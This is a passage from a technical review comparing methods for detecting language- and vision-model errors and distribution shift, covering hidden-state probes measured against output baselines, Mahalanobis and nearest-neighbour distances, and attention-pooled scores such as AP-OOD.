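A detector can predict errors better than chance from question difficulty alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested small language models on ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about events after its training cutoff. A detector that ranked answers only by these three categories would have an AUROC of about 0.68, counting refusals as errors, without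 using any information from inside the model. Much of the category information is also available from a question's wording. Simple text features, such as the year mentioned, distinguished questions from before and after the cutoff with about 95% accuracy.

### Measuring the gain by stacking

The incremental gain, AUROC(*S* + *H*) − AUROC(*S*), measures what the activations *H* add to an output baseline *S*. Extra information cannot lower the best possible AUROC, but a fitted detector may use it badly, so the measured gain can be negative. The measured gain can also be too large if the baseline is weak.

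Li and colleagues measured the gain on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was to recall codes from two public security catalogues, ATT&CK for attackers' techniques and CWE for software weaknesses. A response counted as an error if it contained a code that does not exist. The other task was to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Qwen made 693 errors in 8,664 code responses and 318 errors on 1,750 questions.

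They divided the information outside the hidden layers into five blocks. The table gives the AUROC of each block alone for Qwen.

| Block | Contents for code recall | AUROC | Contents for multiple choice | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The codes in the response | 0.983 | The chosen letter | 0.488 |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of codes | 0.666 | Lengths of the options and word overlap | 0.533 |
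| Text | The full response | 0.929 | The chosen option | 0.530 |
| Generation signals | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence | 0.802 | Entropy and margins over the four letters, token probability, agreement between samples | 0.826 |
| Prompt | The prompt's text and type | 0.646 | The question and all its options | 0.578 |

These blocks differ greatly in size. The generation signals for multiple choice are six numbers, a text block can have up to 100,000 features and Qwen's activation has 3,584 entries. Two-level stacking first reduces each block to one score, so that a large block cannot swamp a small one:

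1. Divide the responses into five parts, keeping all responses to the same prompt together, and set one part aside for testing.
2. Divide the remaining responses into three portions. For each output block, fit a logistic regression on two portions and score the third, rotating until every training response has five scores.
3. Fit a second-level logistic regression that predicts errors from the five scores. This is the baseline, *S*.
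4. Score the activations in the same way, then fit another second-level regression on all six scores. This is *S* + *H*.
5. Refit the first-level regressions on all the training responses, score the test part and pass those scores to both second-level regressions.
6. Repeat until each part has served as the test set, then calculate both AUROCs and subtract.

The rotation in the second step matters because a regression scores the responses it was fitted on more accurately than new ones. Without the rotation, the second level would give too much weight to whichever block overfits most, as may have happened in Chen and colleagues' image detector.

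In stacking, the second level receives only one number per block, so it cannot learn, for example, that a sign of error in the activations matters more when the answer is long. Both detectors share this limitation, which could weaken either one.

### Strong alone, weak in addition

Li and colleagues used a single layer, at 70% of each model's depth, and calculated the intervals below with a paired bootstrap that resampled whole prompts or questions.

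| Model and task | Output baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, code recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Llama, code recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |

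All four intervals are above zero, so the activations contained information that the baseline lacked. But a probe's AUROC when used alone was a poor guide to how much it would add to the baseline. The probes detected invented codes much better than wrong multiple-choice answers, yet they added far less on the code task.

Most of this comes from how the labels were defined. An invented code is an error by definition, and a real code counts as correct even if it belongs to the wrong weakness. A classifier given only the codes therefore reached 0.983 for Qwen, and anyone with the catalogue could look up each code and make no mistakes. A perfect detector could have gained only 0.0111 over the baseline of 0.9889.

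The same codes also appeared in both training and test responses, so the baseline could learn which ones were fake. Li and colleagues planned to test on codes that were absent from training, but shared prompts and codes linked 99.2% of Qwen's responses into one group that they could not split. As a partial substitute, they divided the codes into five sets and tested on each in turn, with labels and activations restricted to that set. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029 (interval 0.014 to 0.043). They treat this as a different prediction task, so it does not directly correct the first result. The change suggests that the gain of 0.0016 depends heavily on codes that appear in both training and test responses.

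On multiple choice, text classifiers given the question and its options reached an AUROC of only 0.578, compared with 0.829 for the probe on activations. Topic and visible difficulty therefore explain little of the probe's success on that task. But the text classifiers used counts of words and word fragments, so a stronger text model might have done better on the same questions.

The gain also depended on how much of the answer the baseline included. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, while Llama wrote explanations with a median length of 886 characters. The original text block contained only the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, Llama's baseline rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689, while the combined detector barely changed, from 0.8061 to 0.8075. The gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.052, so about a third of what had seemed to come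 from the activations was available in the response text. Qwen had almost no extra text to add, and its gain fell only from 0.029 to 0.028.

### A weaker baseline makes the probe look better

Li and colleagues also removed the generation signals from both detectors, which took away the token probabilities, the entropy and the agreement between samples.

| Multiple choice | Output baseline | Both | Gain |
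|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all five blocks | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Qwen, without generation signals | 0.5684 | 0.8251 | 0.2567 |
| Llama, all five blocks | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama, without generation signals | 0.5595 | 0.7816 | 0.2221 |

Qwen's gain grew almost ninefold, while the combined detector's AUROC fell by 0.024. A researcher who chose the design with the larger gain would therefore get the worse detector. Without the generation signals, the combined detectors also did slightly worse than the activations alone, which had AUROCs of 0.829 and 0.792. The four remaining blocks held so little information about errors that including them seems to have added mostly noise.

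A baseline can be too weak even when no information is missing. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the five blocks together had an AUROC of 0.8198, but one of them, the generation signals, had 0.8256 alone. The detector with activations scored 0.029 higher than the five blocks together and 0.023 higher than the generation signals alone.

Li and colleagues anticipated this problem and decided, before the analysis used any true labels, to tolerate a baseline up to 0.02 worse than its best block. All four of their main comparisons met this condition. They then applied a stricter test that required the whole interval for the gain to lie above 0.02, so that a slightly weak baseline could not explain the gain. Only Llama's multiple-choice result passed, although Qwen's lower limit of 0.0189 came close.

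Li and colleagues' data had another flaw: some token probabilities in Qwen's code task were not valid numbers, and the software had silently dropped them from almost every response. After reconstructing the affected values, they found gains of 0.0028 for code recall and 0.0273 for multiple choice, so the overall pattern held. They did not run the same check on Llama.

### Text classifiers as rivals

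*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares a probe with a classifier that uses only the text of the model's reasoning. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 144,000 solutions to the same 35,854 mathematics problems. The text classifier used eleven features, including the frequency of checking and backtracking sentences, the position of the final answer and sentence length. The probe was a small transformer on the activations of two layers at every step of the solution, which made it much more flexible than a linear probe.

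| Detector of wrong final answers | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features, boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe, after removing length, difficulty and similar cues | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, depending on the model and the probe's training loss, and every interval excluded zero. The researchers had decided beforehand that a probe would count as using information from the hidden layers only if it beat the strongest baseline by 0.05. Its lead over that baseline, boosted trees, was about 0.036 on both models, so it did not qualify. Against logistic regression on the same eleven features, the lead would have been 0.059 and 0.071 and the probe would have passed on both models, so how researchers fit the baseline can matter as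 much as which features they give it.

The last row of the table controls for difficulty. The researchers used regression to remove five variables from the probe's score: the length of the solution, the problem's difficulty and source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell by almost 0.09 but stayed well above chance, so the probe had relied partly on these cues and partly on other information. The text classifier had no token probabilities, so the probe's gain of about 0.04 over it would probably shrink against a baseline that included them.

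Kazei compared a probe on a model's activations, taken before the model starts to answer, with four baselines that used the text of the question. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last prompt token, compressed to 16 dimensions. The baselines were also logistic regressions, and one of them also received the category the question's author had assigned for expected difficulty. Kazei reports accuracy instead of AUROC, and measures the probe's margin over the best baseline.

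The probe's margin in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly was 2.4 percentage points on all 784 ConfabQA questions, 3.0 points on questions about events before the training cutoff, and −2.5 points on the obscure questions. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between folds, so none of these margins is clear evidence that the activations helped.

Kazei found much larger margins with another model. On balanced samples from two established question sets, the probe outperformed predictions from the question's text by the following percentage points, with the range over 30 samples in parentheses.

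| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 (2.1 to 6.5) | 9.6 (5.1 to 13.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 (20.6 to 29.0) | 21.3 (19.5 to 22.9) |

The ranges show how much the margin varied with the choice of sample from a fixed pool of answers, and they are narrower than confidence intervals for new questions would be. Kazei suggests that Llama's lead comes from its later training, because that training included refusals for questions the model tended to get confidently wrong, but no experiment isolated the training's effect. Llama declined to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, but refusals do not explain its lead, since margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained when Kazei excluded them. Size does not explain it either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points.

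A probe that predicts errors better than the question's text does may not predict them better than the model's output does. None of Kazei's baselines used token probabilities, so Llama's first-token entropy might have predicted its errors just as well as the probe. The comparison also slightly favors the probe because its score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline is the best of four. The results do show that a probe that does no better than the question's text on one model may do better on another.

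### A fitted entropy score

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used the same labels for entropy and a linear probe. The labels marked sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than error. For example, one physics problem asks for an object's kinetic energy and also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules for each of four floor areas, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 between the smallest area and the largest. They called a problem sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 in any of its four versions. The probe had to separate 70 sensitive problems from 65 stable ones, using activations from before the model answered.

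| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Classifier on the prompt's words | 0.651 |
| Nine measurements without activations | 0.705 |
| Classifier on entropy | 0.727 |
| Probe | 0.760 |
| Nine measurements and activations | 0.772 |

The probe scored 0.11 higher than predictions from the prompt's words and 0.16 higher than predictions from the written reasoning, but only 0.033 higher than entropy (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). The probe's score is also the highest among 28 layers, and the interval does not account for choosing the best layer.

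This interval is too wide to show that the probe and the entropy classifier perform equally, though Mishra and colleagues describe them as on par. It runs from a deficit of 0.07 for the probe to a lead of 0.14. If the true difference were 0.033, it would take roughly ten times as many problems for the interval to exclude zero. The probe's probabilities were slightly more accurate by squared error (0.204 against 0.214), but at a threshold that flagged 10% of stable problems, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the entropy classifier missed 64%.

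Adding activations to the nine other measurements raised the AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. This gain looks larger because the baseline was weak. The nine measurements included entropy but together did worse than entropy alone, as also happened with Qwen's generation signals in Li and colleagues' study. With activations added, the classifier's AUROC was 0.045 higher than the entropy classifier's.

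Difficulty was again a factor. A probe that Mishra and colleagues had trained to predict correct answers detected sensitive problems with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly better than the probe trained to detect sensitivity. After they removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.738, so the two targets overlap only partly.

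### When a small gain is worth having

Near the top of the AUROC scale, a gain as small as 0.0016 can remove a sizable share of the remaining ranking errors. An AUROC of 0.9889 means that 1.11% of pairs are in the wrong order. In Qwen's code task, the baseline ranked an average of about 88 acceptable responses above each erroneous one, and adding the activations reduced this to about 76. The share of misordered pairs fell by 14% for both models on code recall, by 16% for Qwen on multiple choice, and by 17% for Llama once the baseline included its full response. By this measure, the activations helped about equally in all four cases. A reviewer who checks only the first hundred responses may not benefit, because the improvement may occur further down the ranking.

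A probe that adds nothing to the output can still be useful if it replaces a method that needs more computation. Li and colleagues' multiple-choice baseline needed six responses to every question to measure agreement, along with token probabilities and five fitted classifiers. A probe on the activations from a single response had an AUROC of 0.829 for Qwen, against 0.820 for that baseline, and 0.792 for Llama, against 0.769 for the baseline with the full response. Adding the output to the probe raised its AUROC by only 0.020 for Qwen and 0.015 for Llama with the original baseline. The activations and the output held much of the same information about errors, so adding one to the other appeared to help little. Someone who already stores activations could reasonably keep the probe and skip the sampling. Li and colleagues cite Kossen and colleagues (2024), who trained probes to predict semantic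 entropy from activations in order to avoid that sampling.

A small gain can also reflect a poor method of extracting the information. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, logistic regression on the activations gained 0.029, while a neural network on the same activations gained 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports a larger difference between methods on the task of separating problems that the model seemed unable to solve from problems where a promising solution went irreparably wrong partway through. Classifiers on the activations had AUROCs of 0.580 and 0.646 on the two models, below the best baseline without activations (0.618 and 0.666). Classifiers on transcoder features from the same layers reached 0.667 and 0.721. Transcoders are separately trained networks that describe part of a layer's computation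 with many features, most of them inactive. These features made the input at least 40 times as wide, and the researchers did not test a random expansion of the same width, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the transcoders themselves.

Better extraction does not always help much. For the code task, Li and colleagues turned each code into a statement that it exists in the catalogue, then took the activations for that statement. The AUROC of the activations alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. About 94% of the test statements appeared word for word in the training data, so memorisation may explain part of even this improvement.

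### What a fair comparison has to report

Li and colleagues recommend publishing four numbers together: the AUROC of the output baseline, of the activations alone, of the two combined, and the gain. The problems in these four studies suggest several further requirements:

- The baseline should have the same training labels as the probe, and it should use the answer up to the same point.
- It should include the wording of the question and the answer as well as the token probabilities. Length and known difficulty should have their own scores.
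- Each part of the baseline should also have its own AUROC. If one part does better than the whole, the gain should start from that part.
- Researchers should put as much effort into fitting the baseline as the probe. If they try several layers or classifiers for the probe, they should choose among them without the test data.
- The gain needs a paired interval that keeps related responses together, and the paper should state the number of errors as well as the number of inputs.
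- The costs belong beside the scores, including how many answers the baseline has to sample and whether the user can get access to activations at all.

Of the four studies, only the one by Li and colleagues combined the wording of questions and answers with token probabilities in one baseline for detecting wrong answers. Their results cover two models of similar size, one subject and a single layer. They planned to measure the gain separately for answers with high and low token probability, which would have shown whether activations help most with confident errors. They abandoned that analysis because the invalid token values in the code task affected the probabilities they needed to sort the answers.

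## Detecting inputs from a different distribution

Hidden activations can reveal unfamiliar inputs that detectors based on the model's output miss, but how well this works depends heavily on the method. One method trains a probe on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Another measures how far an activation is from those of the training data, and needs no such examples. Either method can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor at detecting wrong answers, because models often answer unfamiliar inputs correctly.

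### Learning from outliers

A supervised shift probe is trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it can learn any difference between them, including an irrelevant one. If all the unfamiliar photographs in its training set are slightly blurred, the probe can separate the two groups perfectly by detecting blur. It may then classify a sharp photograph as familiar even if it shows something absent from the network's training data. This may be why Gorbett and Blanchard's image detector did worse on types of failure that were missing from its own training data.

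In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on a frozen English–French translation model. They trained a binary classifier on the model's activations for 100,000 familiar sentences and 100,000 outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of Mahalanobis distance, which used only the familiar sentences.

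| Unfamiliar text | Classifier trained with web text (%) | Mahalanobis distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Koran translations | 96.4 | 74.5 |
| Film subtitles | 91.6 | 87.3 |
| News from 2014 | 88.4 | 49.1 |
| Medical text | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Legal text | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| Average over all eight test sets | 84.7 | 71.0 |

Using web text as outliers helped a great deal on average, so outliers are worth using when a developer knows roughly which shifts to expect. But on legal text the classifier was near chance, and another detector that used the same web text had an AUROC of 30.1%, well below chance. Legal text may differ from the training data in the opposite direction to web text. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the choice of outliers determines where the detector's boundary lies.

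### Mahalanobis distance

A label-free score describes only the familiar activations and flags whatever falls far from them. "Label-free" here means that it needs no labelled outliers, although many versions still use the class labels of the training data. The best known is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an activation *h* to the mean activation *μ*_c of class *c*:

*d*²_c(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

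The covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry of the activation varies and which entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse makes differences count for less in directions where familiar activations vary a lot. In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced a version that estimates a separate mean for each class and one Σ shared by all classes, then scores each input by its distance to the nearest mean (described in Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*).

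Suppose a network's activations have two entries, each with a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The mean activation is (0, 0) for cats and (3, 3) for dogs. For an activation (*x*, *y*), the squared distance to the cat mean is (*x*² − 1.6*xy* + *y*²)/0.36.

| Activation | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Probability of "cat" |
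|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0.993 |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 4.4 | 0.841 |
| (1, −1) | 10 | 20 | 0.993 |

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the cat mean, but (1, −1) has a much larger Mahalanobis distance because one entry rises while the other falls, which breaks the usual pattern. The last column assumes that cats and dogs are equally common and that each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Under these assumptions, softmax confidence is the same for (1, −1) as for a typical cat, and lower for the ordinary point (1, 1).

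Expanding the formula shows where the warning goes:

*d*²_c(*h*) = *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h* − 2*μ*_cᵀΣ⁻¹*h* + *μ*_cᵀΣ⁻¹*μ*_c

With a shared covariance, the term *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h* is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares two classes. The remaining comparison is linear in *h* and is called linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that separates classes with flat boundaries. The classifier can choose between cat and dog without the cancelled term, but detecting a shift in the inputs requires it. Softmax discards this term just as it discards a constant added to every logit.

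If the outliers formed one Gaussian cluster with the same covariance Σ as the familiar activations, the best supervised linear probe would have weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(*μ*_out − *μ*_in), where *μ*_out and *μ*_in are the two means. Its score would change only with movement along this weight vector. An input whose activation moved from *μ*_in in the opposite direction would therefore get a lower outlier score than a typical familiar input. Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, grows with movement away from *μ*_in in any direction.

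### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance works poorly when familiar activations do not form the rounded clusters it assumes. For example, if the activations of one class are spread evenly around a circle with a radius of 5, their mean is the centre of the circle. An unfamiliar input whose activation lands there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, which marks it as maximally familiar, even though the nearest training activation is 5 units away.

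A nearest-neighbour score would flag this input. The score is the distance from a new activation to the closest stored training activations, for example the average over the nearest *K*. That average is 5 at the centre of the circle, but it would be smaller for a new activation on the circle, where training activations are close by.

This flexibility requires much more memory than storing class means and a covariance matrix. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 computes 2,048 numbers for each at its last hidden layer, so the full reference set holds 2.6 billion numbers. A thousand class means and one covariance matrix need about 6 million. Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a compromise that takes features from several layers, divides each class into clusters, and stores only the smallest and largest value of each feature in each cluster. For each cluster in a new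 image's predicted class, the method counts the features that fall outside these limits, and the lowest count is the image's score.

### Near and far shifts

Distance scores work best on inputs that look very different from the training data. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) distinguish semantic shifts, where new classes appear, from covariate shifts, where the classes stay the same but the images look different, for example because of blur or noise. They call a semantic shift near if the new dataset resembles the training classes and far if it does not. For a CIFAR-10 network, they count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. A CIFAR-100 pickup truck looks much like the trucks in CIFAR-10, so its activation is likely to be close to theirs.

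Whether a dataset counts as near, mid or far depends on the network's training data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) sorted datasets into these groups by measuring distances between them in the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Images of house numbers fell into the mid group for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and into the far group for one trained on Tiny ImageNet.

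### Which layers help

Guglielmo and Masana trace the idea of combining layers to an ensemble by Lee and colleagues that computed Mahalanobis distances at several hidden layers. Two methods from 2022 used hidden activations differently. Head2Toe trained a classifier on the joined activations of many layers to adapt a network to new tasks, and ASH altered hidden activations to improve a shift score computed from the logits.

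Guglielmo and Masana tested whether a single hidden layer was enough to detect distribution shifts. They applied the energy formula, which Liu and colleagues had used on logits, to the activations of every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Score | Near shifts | Far shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| Energy of the best hidden layer | 90.25 | 96.00 |
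| All layers' energies, nearest neighbours | 85.09 | 88.98 |
| All layers' energies, Mahalanobis distance | 66.53 | 87.59 |
| Lee and colleagues' ensemble | 60.43 | 73.90 |

The researchers used the true familiar-or-unfamiliar labels to choose the best hidden layer, which looks like a clear improvement, and to decide whether a high or low score meant an unfamiliar image. A user who does not know which shift to expect cannot make either choice. Some of the best layers gave lower energy to unfamiliar images, the opposite of what the method predicts, so an AUROC of 20% would have counted as 80%.

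The fairer results come from combining all the layers' energies without using outliers, and every such combination was worse on average than energy computed from the logits. The Mahalanobis combination beat the logits on digits, house numbers (94.3% against 91.8%) and textures, but on scenes it reached only 63.7%, against 89.3% for the logits. (According to the paper's text, the improvements came from the nearest-neighbour combination, but its table shows them for Mahalanobis distance.) Each layer contributed only one number to these combinations, so the results give little indication of what a detector could do with the full activations.

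Across three network designs and four training sets, the hand-picked layer beat the logits in 10 of 12 tests on far shifts but only 6 of 12 on near ones. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 90.9% on near shifts with the logits and 79.4% with its best hidden layer. The gains from using hidden layers were more consistent on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, which early layers detected well. For images with added Gaussian noise, AUROC rose from 84.4% with the logits to 99.7% with the best hidden layer.

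Retraining the network improves detection more, but it means the model is no longer frozen. When Guglielmo and Masana trained every convolutional layer to give different energies to familiar images and outliers, AUROC on far shifts reached 98.5%, compared with 84.9% for the logits of a normally trained network. But accuracy on the original task fell from 82.3% to 78.2%.

### Averaging confidence across layers

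In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) combined layers without needing outliers or training. They passed each CLIP layer's activation through the model's final projection and used its similarities to the class names to get probabilities for that layer. Their baseline is the top probability at the last layer, which is CLIP's version of MSP.

Single middle layers rarely did better than the last layer. Averaging the top probabilities of up to five layers, always including the last, worked better for some models. The table shows AUROC in percent, with ImageNet as the familiar data.

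| CLIP model | Shift | Last layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Near, two datasets | 68.12 | 75.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | Far, four datasets | 90.83 | 93.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | Far, four datasets | 89.87 | 93.42 |
| ResNet-50x4 | Far | 89.95 | 90.80 |
| ViT-L/14 | Far | 91.66 | 91.70 |

The change in AUROC varied widely between datasets. With ViT-B/16, AUROC rose from 86.2% to 94.8% on textures but fell from 92.6% to 89.7% on SUN, a collection of scenes. When the familiar data came from Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs that often contain several objects, the average rose from 92.7% to 93.5%. The paper claims the best average here too, but its table lists 94.6% for a rival method.

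Averaging helps only if the added layers make different mistakes from the last layer and still carry some information about the classes. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found this combination mainly in the smaller CLIP transformers, whose layers had quite different activations but often ranked the same class first. In transformers trained on class labels, earlier layers spread their probability almost evenly over the classes, and averaging them in changed little.

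The researchers chose the layers by scoring a set of familiar images with each candidate combination and keeping the one whose histogram of scores had the lowest entropy, meaning the scores were most tightly bunched. Tight bunching should make unfamiliar images easier to distinguish, but it doesn't guarantee this, because a score that gave every image the same value would be perfectly bunched and useless. In their tests, randomly chosen layers did about as well on average, but their performance varied much more, so the rule's main benefit may be avoiding bad combinations.

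The extra layers took little computation, raising the average time per image with ViT-B/16 from 218 to 225 milliseconds. Combining layers also improved detection with scores other than the top probability. Averaged over a ResNet and two transformers, it raised AUROC by 2.4 percentage points for energy and 3.4 for entropy, although detection with the maximum logit got slightly worse on ViT-B/32.

### Language models and the problem of averaging tokens

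A distance score for a text first has to combine the vectors of its tokens. In 2023, Ren and colleagues averaged the vectors and computed the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Hofmann and colleagues show with a small example how averaging can remove the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

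The method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. For a learned direction *w*, the weight of token vector *z* is proportional to exp(*β w*·*z*), where *β* controls how strongly the average concentrates on tokens that point along *w*. With *w* = (1, 1) and *β* = 1, the familiar text's tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and the pooled vector's product with *w* is 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens get equal weights, and the product is 0. AP-OOD pools all the training tokens in the same way, which also gives a product of 1.93 here, and uses the squared difference between the text's product and the training product as the distance. The distance is 0 for the familiar text and 3.7 for the unfamiliar one.

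The full score adds up these squared differences over many directions:

*d*² = Σ_j (*w*_j·*z̄*_j − *w*_j·*μ*_j)²

Here *z̄*_j is the text's pooled vector for direction *j*, and *μ*_j is the pooled vector of the whole training set. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts the directions to lower the average distance on familiar text. An extra term, −Σ ln‖*w*_j‖², stops the directions from all shrinking to zero. If *β* is zero, every token gets the same weight. If there are also as many directions as dimensions, the score can reproduce ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

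Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on the small language model Pythia-160M and on models for summarising news and translating English into French. The table gives average AUROCs in percent. For the summarisation and translation models, the results are for the tokens the models wrote, so that the activation scores and the output scores cover the same text.

| Detector | Pythia-160M | Summarisation | Translation |
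|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 77.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.8 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.3 | 88.5 | 74.4 |
| AP-OOD | 86.7 | 96.4 | 77.4 |

On Pythia, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, applied to the activations, detect unfamiliar text less well than perplexity, which is computed from the output. AP-OOD uses the same activations and beats perplexity by nine points. An experiment on the summarisation model suggests that the pooling is responsible. With the article's own tokens as input and the same number of directions, AP-OOD's AUROC was 84.1% when *β* was zero and 99.0% when it was 0.25.

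Perplexity is worst at detecting out-of-distribution inputs in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the many equally good summaries of any article, which make the model uncertain even on familiar news. Translation allows less choice of wording.

AP-OOD's lead over perplexity on Pythia comes almost entirely from two of the five test sets. It scored 88.0% to perplexity's 65.1% on 4chan posts, and 68.1% to 48.3% on companies' annual reports. On articles about long Covid, clinical notes and tweets, the two methods were within 2.3 points. Annual reports are full of stock phrases, which may make them easy to predict even for a model that has seen few of them. On 4chan posts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 35.3%, so it usually ranked the posts as more familiar than the training text.

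Perplexity also did better on those two sets when the detectors were set to accept 95% of familiar texts. At that setting, AP-OOD accepted 88.3% of the 4chan posts and perplexity accepted 72.7%. The average acceptance rates over all five sets were close, at 55.8% for AP-OOD and 59.3% for perplexity.

AP-OOD also used some outliers. The researchers trained the label-free version on familiar text alone, but chose settings such as *β* by testing which values best detected a separate set of outliers. Perplexity has no such settings. It is also hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to larger language models, because their training data covers most kinds of text and developers often keep it secret.

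In one test that included maximum softmax probability (MSP), Hofmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to recognise seven machines by their sound, then tested it on recordings of eight others. With each method's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar recordings, MSP wrongly accepted 36.4% of the unfamiliar ones and AP-OOD 22.4%.

AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 articles, while Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds. The summarisation model took 28 milliseconds to encode the articles and 35 seconds to generate the summaries. Rejecting an article before generation starts can therefore save far more computation than the detector uses.

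### When a shift is not an error

A shift detector helps to find errors only as far as the shift causes them. If a detector gives one score to all familiar inputs and a higher one to all shifted inputs, its AUROC for errors is

½ + ½ × (share of errors that are shifted − share of right answers that are shifted).

The table uses the accuracies that Guérin and colleagues measured on brightened CIFAR-10 photographs. It assumes a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and shifted images and a detector that separates the two perfectly.

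| Shifted images | Network's accuracy on them (%) | AUROC for shift (%) | AUROC for errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift that does no harm | 93.7 | 100 | 50 |
| Brightness doubled | 80.4 | 100 | 65 |
| Brightness tripled | 55.2 | 100 | 75 |
| Brightness quadrupled | 37.9 | 100 | 81 |
| New classes | 0 | 100 | 97 |

As a network generalises better, its errors depend less on the shift, and it correctly classifies a larger share of the inputs that a shift detector flags. A more sensitive shift detector can then be worse at catching errors. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, energy computed from the logits barely detected changes in brightness, with an AUROC of 56.5%, while the best hidden layer reached 83.0%. If the network still classifies most of the altered photographs correctly, a user who wants to catch errors may be better off with the logits.

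Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a score that does well on both tasks. They compared many scores on two image classifiers, a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, each trained on four datasets. To test shift detection, they removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging ordinary errors neither helped nor hurt a score. They ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC instead of AUROC, then used significance tests to find the groups of scores tied for first.

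| Task | Scores often in the top group, VGG-13 | Scores often in the top group, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, several kinds of entropy |
| Near shifts | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid and far shifts | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide uses neighbouring training activations, fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and CTM compares an activation with the typical one for its class. Kernel PCA learns a compressed description of familiar activations and measures the error when a new activation is reconstructed from it. No score was best on every task. The probability-based scores detected errors best on both networks, while scores based on activations or gradients mostly outperformed them as the shift grew.

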